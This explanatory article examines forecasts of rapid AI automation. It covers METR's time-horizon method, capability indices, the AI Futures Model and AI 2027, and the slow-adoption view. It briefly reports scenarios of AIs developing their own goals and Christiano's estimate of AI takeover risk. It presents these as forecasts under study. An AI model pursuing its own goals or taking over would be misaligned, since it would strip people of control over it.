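# Forecasts of rapid AI automation: how to judge extrapolations that go beyond the evidence

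## What is being forecast and how progress is measured

Forecasts of AI automation are estimates of when AI will be able to do the work that people now do, and of how quickly businesses and economies will change once it can. They differ by decades. Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research within a year or two and most office work soon afterwards, while others expect a slow change over a working lifetime. Nobody has yet observed these events, so every forecast extrapolates beyond the evidence, and forecasts differ in how far they extrapolate and on what grounds.

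Three broad views recur. The rapid-automation view is that AI will soon automate AI research and that the resulting feedback will bring sweeping automation within years. Its best-known statement is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. The slow-adoption view is that AI's effects will take decades because organisations, rules and people change slowly, regardless of what models can do in tests. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, also published in April 2025. The measured-trend view is that forecasts should extend observed trends at their observed rate and claim little beyond them.

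"Optimistic" here means expecting fast progress, whether or not the forecaster expects the outcome to be good. Many people who expect the fastest progress dread it. When Kokotajlo moved his dates forward in November 2026, he described himself as "scared, sad, and angry", in a statement that the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces.

### The milestones

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, Holden Karnofsky proposed the term in 2016, and later forecasters tried to make it measurable, for instance as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. In practice, the term usually means AI that can do most human cognitive work. An AI could have that ability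 for years before its effect on the economy showed up in any statistics.

Because the term is broad, people who expect rapid automation name narrower milestones along the way. The most detailed set comes from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an *automated coder* as AI good enough that a leading AI developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could reach this milestone and still employ engineers.

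A *superhuman AI researcher* can do every part of AI research better than the best human researchers. It differs from an automated coder mostly in what the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls research taste, meaning skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. An AI with excellent coding skills but mediocre taste would run experiments quickly, but people would still decide which ones were worth running.

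*AI that can do all white-collar work* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, including law and accounting as well as AI research. The project calls this top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI. The project models this milestone less carefully than the other two, and describes its translation from research ability to general ability as very rough.

A forecast that gives a year without naming the milestone therefore tells a reader little. In November 2026, the project's forecasters all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. A headline about "AI in 2027" could describe either forecast, though the forecasters considered the first event likely and the second about as likely as not.

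The gap widens when forecasters come from different disciplines. Sarma and colleagues observe that a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a looser term for AI at or above human level across most economically valuable work. The researcher is forecasting when a capability will first exist, probably inside the company that built it, while the economist is forecasting when productivity or employment will measurably change. Deployment comes between the two, when the capability enters widely used products and workflows.

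The wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of human occupations. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the economic deployment that full automation would also require. But machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every occupation, and 69 years is hard to take as a considered estimate of the delay between these milestones. The AI Futures Project cites the survey's sensitivity to the form of its questions as a sign that few experts have thought much about such forecasts.

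### How METR builds a time horizon

There is no direct measure of how far AI is from any of these milestones, so forecasters start from how current models perform on tests. A benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a score, stops being informative once models get nearly everything right, and scores on its harder replacement are not comparable with the old ones. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, addressed this problem by grading tasks according to how long a skilled person needs to complete them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

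METR first recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on tasks with written instructions and an automatic scorer. The easiest tasks take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs many times faster on graphics chips takes eight hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which is an average on a logarithmic scale. Where it has no usable timings, it uses an expert's estimate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that 29% of the 228 tasks in the current suite rely on such estimates.

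Next the AI model attempts every task several times (about eight in the original study), and the scorer marks each run as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to that decline:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task, and *t* is the task's length in human time. METR estimates *h* and β for each model from its successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time. The slope β determines how sharply *p* changes as *t* moves away from *h*.

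In an invented example, model A has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A 15-minute task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so the expression equals 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the success rate is 77%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which *p* reaches 0.8. The expression must then equal about 1.39, so the task is 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 halvings shorter than the horizon, or roughly 12 minutes long. Model B has the same slope and twice the horizon.

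| Task length for a skilled person | Model A (horizon 1 hour) | Model B (horizon 2 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 65% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 23% |

In the example, doubling the horizon raises success on the one-hour task only from 50% to 65%. The choice of success rate matters more. The 80% horizon in the example is a fifth of the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter in real models. They had too few tasks to measure horizons at very high success rates, such as 95%, with any confidence.

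The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans, not how long they take the AI. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, warns against reading it as the time an agent can work unattended. The horizon also depends on which people METR times. On a small set of repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code, so a task that takes a newcomer an hour may take a maintainer a few minutes. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

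Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount, though METR's formula assumes it does. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve to the data and found that difficulty for AI barely rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

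METR's plot of each model's horizon against its release date shows the horizon doubling every several months. METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth is a pattern in the results rather than an artefact of the formula. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute this pattern.

### What a capabilities index adds

METR's tasks come almost entirely from software and research. A *capabilities index* covers a wider range by combining each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, on which METR based an estimate of the company's pace of progress in November 2026, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. The ECI's method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*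 (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The paper fits these values to all the known scores at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Models can be compared without having taken the same tests. If X and Y share one benchmark, and Y and Z share another, Y's results connect X with Z. A chain of such overlaps puts an easy test from years ago and a hard one from this year on a single scale.

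The zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary, so only differences are meaningful. By the formula, each added point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. If a year's progress triples the odds on some benchmark, a score of 10% becomes 25% after one year, 50% after two, 75% after three and 90% after four. The index rises by the same number of points every year, while the test score rises slowly, then faster, then slowly again.

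A constant gain in points each year also corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between their capability scores and the logarithm of METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect). On that line, a gain of 0.55 units on their original scale, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, corresponds to a horizon 7.6 times as long. So forecasters who report steady progress on the index and those who report exponential progress in horizons may be describing the same trend. If the index began to rise faster, horizons would double more quickly.

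A single overall score covers a wider range of abilities than a time horizon, but its units have no meaning outside the tests, whereas a horizon is measured in hours. A single score also hides specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall score implied, and several Claude models did worse than theirs implied on a benchmark that involves images.

### Three ways of going beyond the evidence

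The simplest forecast extends a measured trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* extends METR's trend to tasks that take a working day (8 hours), week (40), month (167) and year (2,000), and presents the resulting dates as what happens if the trend continues. Such a forecast needs a reason to think that whatever drove the trend will keep driving it, and error bars are not such a reason. Kwa and colleagues resampled their tasks, runs and models, and got a range of dates for a one-month horizon that was only about two years wide, centred on mid-2029. They add that most of their uncertainty comes from possible changes to the trend and from whether the tasks resemble real work. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far, which would justify extending METR's trend by a few years but not by thirty. The project also lists factors that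 could flatten the trend sooner, including limits on chip production, investment and energy.

A bolder forecast is that the curve will steepen into *superexponential growth*, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. This forecast needs a mechanism, because the past rate by itself gives no reason to expect a faster one. The AI Futures Project proposes two. The first is that AI may speed up the research that produces better AI, a feedback loop also known as recursive self-improvement. The second is that an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so a curve that leads to such an AI must eventually turn vertical, though this doesn't establish when the steepening would begin.

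Slight bends in the trend change forecasts a great deal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the horizon is 16 hours and the next doubling takes four months. A horizon of one working year is seven doublings away. At a constant pace, it arrives in 28 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it arrives in 21 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40. If each takes 10% more, it arrives in 38. Yet after three doublings, the faster and slower paths each differ from the constant one by little more than a month, which is well within the noise of real measurements. Actual forecasts show the same sensitivity. In December 2025, Kokotajlo reported that replacing the superexponential curve with an exponential one, while keeping his other settings, delayed the forecast arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034.

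A forecast can also move from one quantity to another, such as from a test score to a job, or from a job to the economy. However confident the forecaster is in the curve, this step needs evidence that links the two quantities, and that evidence is often weak. For example, using time horizons to predict when an automated coder will arrive requires deciding what horizon such a coder would have, and the AI Futures Project calls its figure a guess. Kokotajlo wonders whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough, or whether it would have to be 100 years. Those two thresholds are about ten doublings apart, which is more than three years even at one doubling every four months. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their own threshold because new employees begin to be worth their pay at about that point. This is an analogy with people, and they caution that a one-month horizon on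 software tasks is not the same as general competence at month-long work.

Readers have often ignored that caution. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that people misread METR's study as showing that AI would replace most workers within five years, although it covered tidy technical tasks and other abilities might improve at different rates. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside AI companies now show that such forecasts overstate what AI does in real work. Forecasting effects on the whole economy, rather than on single jobs, also requires evidence about how fast firms adopt a tool and reorganise around it, which tests of models don't provide.

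Forecasters can avoid guessing what a test score means for a job by extrapolating an economic quantity instead, but they then have to extrapolate much further. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project extrapolated revenue at the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The calculation assumes that the growth rate will hold while revenue increases 5,000-fold, and the project itself points out that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

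## The case for rapid automation through AI research

The case for rapid automation rests on a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers build better AI, and not just on revenue or test scores continuing to rise at the present rate. Researchers at AI companies write code, run experiments and decide what to try next, and AI systems already do some of this work. The loop can run inside one company, without banks or hospitals adopting AI first. People who hold this view therefore think the slow spread of earlier technologies is a poor guide to how soon very capable AI will exist.

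### The storyline of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* presents the argument as a story with specific dates, which one of its co-authors outlines in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the story, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027, coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially. This starts an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves AI. AI passes the human level around mid-2027 and by early 2028 reaches *superintelligence*, meaning it is much better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task.

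The American government becomes alarmed early in 2027, perhaps because of what AI could do in cyberwarfare, and draws the AI companies into a role like that of defence contractors. China steals the weights of the leading American AI, which are the numbers needed to run it. It stays almost level with the United States, and an arms race follows.

The key step is the arrival of a *superhuman coder*. Working alone, this AI would be as productive as an AI company in which every programmer was as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. The dates for the later steps are based on estimates of how long human researchers alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, and how much AI would speed up their work. At a tenfold speed-up, work that would take people ten years takes one. In the forecast, each milestone brings a larger speed-up, so the last steps pass within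 months.

The story has alternative endings, and its numerical forecasts are in the appendices. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who helped write it, acknowledges in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that many of its details are individually unlikely. He recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20% to the AIs developing the particular goals they have in the story. The authors also didn't think the story's pace was more likely than not. Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. A reader can reject the plot and still accept the forecast, which depends on how soon AI automates coding and how much faster research then becomes.

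### From time horizons to an automated coder

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the forecasting models behind the scenario after finding that they contained a bug and neglected diminishing returns to research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the replacement, called the AI Futures Model.

It tracks AI's ability through *effective compute*, the amount of computation that present-day training methods would need to produce an equally capable AI. Effective compute is the computation a company uses for training multiplied by its software efficiency. If a company triples its training computation and its researchers find methods that need half as much for the same result, effective compute rises sixfold.

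The project redraws METR's trend against effective compute instead of release dates, using its estimate of how effective compute would have grown if people had done all the research. It then extends the curve to its estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, and reads off the effective compute there. Neither a chip shortage nor faster research would change this level. A shortage would delay the date on which a company reached it and faster research would bring that date forward, effects that a curve drawn against dates cannot separate.

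Extending the curve requires judging how much easier each doubling of the horizon gets and what horizon to stop at. Lifland argued for a required horizon of about 130 years of human work. A colleague chose a lower figure, thinking that experiments and research taste would replace coding as a company's bottleneck at a horizon far below 125 years.

The curve could also level off first, if present methods lack something essential. Kokotajlo replies that over the past ten years deep learning, the technique behind current AI, has overcome one supposed limit after another. He takes two remaining limits seriously. AI systems do not keep learning on the job as people do, and they need far more data than people to learn the same thing. But he doubts that companies must solve either problem before AI can do nearly all AI research. He argues that a company could regularly retrain a system on what all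 its deployed copies had learned. Faster research would then find the missing methods sooner. This reply fails if AI needs those methods before it can speed up research much, and nobody has settled whether it does.

### From faster coding to faster research

AI will do some coding long before it does all of it. The AI Futures Model represents the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute with an S-shaped curve. The curve reaches 100% at the level required for an automated coder, and the project adjusts the curve's shape to match an estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today.

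Coding tasks substitute poorly for one another, so the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the rest. A reader who wrote out the model's equations gives this formula for total coding labour:

$$L = \left(\int_0^1 G_i^{-2}\, di\right)^{-1/2}$$

Here *G* is the labour, human and AI, that goes into task *i*. A task that gets little labour adds a large amount to the integral and pulls *L* down. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for a share *f* of the tasks and human programmers move to the rest. Each remaining task then gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as much human labour as before, and *L* rises by a factor of (1 − *f*)<sup>−3/2</sup>. Many programmers working side by side achieve less than one programmer working proportionately faster, so in the model the gain in speed is roughly the square root of *L*.

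| Share of coding tasks that AI does | Coding labour | Coding speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 32 times | 5.6 times |
| 99% | 1,000 times | 32 times |

These are upper limits, because no company has unlimited AI labour. They show why a forecaster can expect a modest effect from AI that does half the coding and a very large one from AI that does nearly all of it.

Even unlimited coding would not make research infinitely fast, because researchers also need chips to run experiments. The model combines coding speed and experiment compute so that an abundance of one only partly makes up for a shortage of the other. Its builders estimate that free, instant coding would speed up research by a factor of between 2 and about 200 (their 90% range), so they know very little about a step on which the argument depends.

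Better research taste can compensate for a shortage of chips, because a researcher who chooses better experiments learns more from the same number of them. In the model, the median researcher at an AI company has a taste of 1 and a researcher in the top 0.1% has a taste of 3.7, so each experiment the top researcher chooses is worth 3.7 times as much as one the median researcher chooses. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. When AI overtakes the weakest human researchers, it replaces them, and the company's average taste rises slightly. Once AI is better than nearly everyone, the average rises as fast as AI's taste.

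Multiplying taste *T* by the rate of experiments *X* gives research effort, which determines how fast software efficiency *S* grows:

$$\text{growth rate of } S = \frac{T \times X}{S^{k}}$$

The exponent *k* measures how much harder it gets to find improvements as software efficiency, *S*, rises. A higher *S* increases effective compute, which lets AI do more of the coding and improves its research taste, and both raise research effort again. How long a company takes to get from an automated coder to a superhuman AI researcher depends on how short it is of experiment compute, how good AI's research taste is when coding becomes fully automated, and how quickly that taste improves afterward.

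### When progress sustains itself

A feedback loop can speed up progress once and then fade, or it can keep accelerating it. To see what decides between them, suppose that AI does all the research and the company gets no more chips. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Doubling software efficiency lets the company run twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips, and so do twice as much research. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more effort than the last.

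If *r* is 0.7, software efficiency doubles whenever cumulative effort grows by a factor of 2<sup>1/0.7</sup>, or 2.69. Each doubling therefore takes 2.69 times as much effort as the previous one. AI supplies effort only twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2.69/2 = 1.35 times as long as the last, and progress slows down. If *r* is 1.3, the factor is 2<sup>1/1.3</sup>, or 1.70, so each doubling takes 1.70/2 = 0.85 times as long as the last, and progress accelerates. The boundary is at *r* = 1, where the effort required and the effort available both double. In general, each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the later ones take the times shown below.

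| Doubling of software efficiency | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 8.1 months | 6 months | 5.1 months |
| Third | 10.9 months | 6 months | 4.4 months |
| Fifth | 19.7 months | 6 months | 3.2 months |
| First ten together | 27 years | 5 years | 2.7 years |

With *r* at 1.3, software efficiency would become infinite after 41 months. That is impossible, so *r* must fall as software approaches physical limits. The case for rapid automation requires only that *r* stay above 1 long enough for AI to get well past the human level. An *r* of 0.7 still allows a burst of fast progress when AI takes over the research, but the burst fades unless the company adds chips.

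*AI 2027* used settings under which each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, which corresponds to an *r* of about 2. It derived *r* from its own estimate of how long people alone would take to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, a method the team later called crude.

The AI Futures Model is less aggressive because its feedback loop runs through research taste. Its median settings imply that doubling cumulative effort yields about 3.2 doublings of software efficiency, but each doubling of efficiency improves AI's taste by only a quarter of a doubling. Doubling cumulative effort therefore raises the rate of effort by about 0.79 of a doubling, equivalent to an *r* of 0.79, and each doubling of that rate takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, *r* is above 1 and improvements in taste alone are enough to make each doubling faster than the last.

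Companies will also keep adding chips, which the simple condition ignores. The simulations range from superintelligence within months of a superhuman AI researcher to an intelligence explosion that stalls until the company gets more compute. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Lifland gave a 30% chance of superintelligence within one year of an automated coder and a 60% chance within three.

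### Which settings come from data

By the project's own account, only some of its settings have an empirical basis and the rest are intuitive guesses. The settings with the firmest basis describe the past.

| Setting | Basis |
|---|---|
| How fast time horizons have grown so far | METR's measurements |
| How much harder improvements have become to find | Estimates of past growth in software efficiency, research staff and compute |
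| How fast AI's research taste improves | Analogy with how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures |
| How much AI speeds up coding today | Judgement, informed by surveys and experiments |
| How much easier each doubling of the horizon gets | Judgement, from the argument that AI will one day outperform people at tasks of every length |
| What horizon an automated coder needs | Judgement |
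| How much unlimited coding would speed up research | Judgement, with a range from 2 to about 200 |
| How ability at AI research translates into other white-collar work | Judgement, which the project calls very rough |

The results are most sensitive to settings near the middle and bottom of the table. The reader who wrote out the equations found that the date of the automated coder depends heavily on the present doubling time, how much easier later doublings get, and the required horizon. Of these, METR measures only the doubling time. The time from the automated coder to superintelligence depends most on how fast taste improves. The same reader doubted that the model's rule for taste holds far outside the human range. The rule implies that an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable, but no one has observed a researcher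 that far above the median.

Kokotajlo says he trusts the model more for predicting when the automated coder will arrive than for predicting what happens afterwards, though he does not trust it much for either. He uses it because he trusts no other single method more. The project defends modelling on the grounds that forecasters have to weigh the same considerations anyway, and writing them down lets other people change a setting and see what follows. That is a good reason to publish the model, but it does not make a guessed setting more reliable.

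### Coding uplift and revenue as anchors

The required horizon was the weakest setting in the first half of the model. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two other ways of estimating how much effective compute an automated coder needs (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They prefer the one that uses coding *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the simplest version assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals.

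Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. On these estimates, an automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

Estimates of the present uplift vary widely. Kokotajlo took 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value, while Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4 on average in an internal survey in April 2026. Errors in this number have a limited effect on the forecast. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027. Errors in the doubling time matter more. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the extra speed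 (uplift minus 1) doubled every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to three and a half months because the newest system was unusually far above the company's trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to five in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. The surveys would still give the right doubling time if staff always exaggerated the extra speed by the same factor, but would give one that is too short if staff exaggerated more as the tools became more impressive.

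The revenue anchor is based on a past trend in which annual revenue at the leading AI company has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The forecasters extend that trend to guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. Because this method ties revenue to capability rather than to the date, it allows for a slowdown in data-centre construction or a speed-up in research. It leaves out other causes of revenue growth, such as the share of its chips that a company uses to serve customers.

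Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue, although he had guessed the settings without calculating the results. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the settings for all three methods and acknowledge they may have leaned towards what they already believed. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he chose his settings. All three methods also share the model's assumptions about how fast effective compute will grow.

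The August version assigned a lower probability to very fast explosions because it accounted for the time a company needs to train a new system before benefiting from a better method.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Three months later the forecasters concluded that they had been too cautious. METR had estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate from this that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in use, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

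In the AI Futures Model, labour has to become considerably more than 1.7 times as fast to make progress 1.7 times as fast, because faster staff still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

The forecasters therefore expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. That condition matters because they also want the whole industry to pause, and if companies did, a missed date would not refute the forecast. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a statement that Zvi quotes. The team reached its conclusion in several ways.

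| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, assuming that software progress can sustain itself | During 2027 |
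| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

Several of these methods assume no further acceleration from automation. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line is enough to reach 2027, so a reader can doubt that *r* exceeds 1 and still find the date plausible. But the estimate of the recent pace is based on about a year of progress, much of the evidence comes from one company, and the team itself suspects that staff exaggerate their own speed-up.

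The team got the February date by running its existing model and keeping only the small minority of simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In the typical remaining simulation, AI had matched the median researcher's taste by September. Filtering this way is reasonable if the model has the right structure and the team had only chosen settings that were too cautious. If the structure is wrong, the remaining simulations match November's figure for the wrong reasons and are no guide to 2027. The team looked for the cause of its error but reached no firm conclusion. When it also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later.

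Some separate evidence suggests that AI has good research taste. In August, Halstead reported preliminary results from a test of research taste that P-Zero Research was developing. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as human experts on the test's tasks. However, the tasks all had answers that the testers could verify, while a researcher choosing a direction for the next year has no answer to check against.

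Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), goes further than the AI Futures team. She writes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study and read only the public version. METR's estimate shows that progress has sped up. Compounding would also require the faster progress to produce further speed-ups, which a single estimate of the current pace cannot establish.

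Tom Davidson, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), distinguishes the claim that AI will soon automate research from the claim that an intelligence explosion will follow. More capable AI adds labour to the total research effort, which produces more capable AI. He asks whether this loop would accelerate if the amount of compute stayed fixed. Taking METR's report at face value, he moved strongly towards expecting AI to automate research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. AI could therefore replace every human researcher in 2027 without superintelligence following quickly.

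Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, once wrote a well-known argument that AI takeoff would be slow. In November 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. He put the risk of AI taking over within that year closer to 10% than to 1%. In a lecture that month, which Christiano and Wiblin published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he acknowledged that his estimates of takeover risk are not based on a quantitative model or comparable past events, and that any such number is a subjective opinion.

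He argues partly from mathematics. As BetaKit reports in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he thinks AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had seen, and he asks what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He grants that machine learning is messier and depends more on compute, but points out that it attracts far more money and attention. The dependence on compute is a serious difference, because machine-learning researchers often have to run an expensive experiment to find out whether an idea works, whereas mathematicians can check a proof without training anything. The precedent is therefore better evidence that AI can have good ideas than that machine-learning research will speed up as much as mathematics.

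These forecasters did not reach their conclusions independently. They all drew on METR's report, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's post before she published it. Most outsiders cannot check the most important evidence because Anthropic withheld it from the report's public version, as Mother Jones notes in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Cotra herself wants far more concrete evidence, and of better quality.

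Some people who take the argument seriously give it lower odds. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In a conversation that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave a roughly 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both agreed that even a 20% chance is high enough to require a plan.

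## The case for slow change through gradual adoption

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about when AI will be able to do the work. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think this date matters less than most forecasters suppose. A capability changes the economy only after companies have built products on it, people have learned to use them, and organisations have rearranged their work. In their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades.

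"AI as Normal Technology" puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. It rejects the picture of AI as a separate species that determines its own future. The phrase is also partly intended as advice to treat AI as a tool and keep control of it, which makes the forecast harder to check. Rapid change could mean that the forecast was wrong or that people ignored the advice.

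The forecast is that AI's effects will be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, so a breakthrough would not count against it. Some readers accepted the forecast in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told these readers in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they might have misunderstood the argument, because a weak model does not support it.

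### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the standard theory of how new technologies spread, which separates invention, innovation (product development) and diffusion. They divide diffusion into individuals learning a tool and institutions changing to suit it, because the first can happen long before the second.

| Stage | Example from software | What limits its speed |
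|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models that can write code | The cost of computation, the need for data from real use, and researchers' habit of crowding into popular ideas |
| Product development | Coding agents | The work of making an unpredictable model dependable in a particular job |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn what to hand over and how to check it | The pace at which people change their habits |
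| Adaptation | Teams make their own software instead of buying one package built for millions (Narayanan's guess) | New training, organisation and laws, which many parties have to agree on |

The delays add up. Most of the technology behind the web existed by the mid-1990s, but developers took another decade or two to realise the potential of web applications. In December 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor thought that products making full use of the AI available then might also take a decade or more.

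Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a capability, from diffusion, which depends on what people do with it and for how long. OpenAI can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. Yet almost a year after it released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment probably speeds up diffusion slightly, but they think it mostly makes diffusion feel faster, because everyone with access must keep deciding whether to use each new feature.

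Adaptation is the slowest stage because it requires people to coordinate. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious. AI also tends to speed up steps that don't limit how fast the whole process runs. Earlier software has already sped up the easy steps, and regulation or other outside constraints often limit the rest. In law, cheaper drafting can lead both sides to file more documents, which leaves neither better off.

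### The electrification of factories

Narayanan's main precedent for this last stage is the electrification of factories. In his 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on*, he describes how a steam-powered factory ran on one massive engine, with belts and gears carrying power the length of the building. When electricity arrived, owners gained little at first because they replaced the steam plant and changed nothing else. Electricity could deliver power wherever a machine needed it, but to benefit from this, owners had to lay out the floor around the assembly line, which changed how they trained, hired and dismissed workers. By Narayanan's account this took 40 years. He thinks companies that expect AI agents to be "drop-in replacements" for employees are repeating the early owners' mistake.

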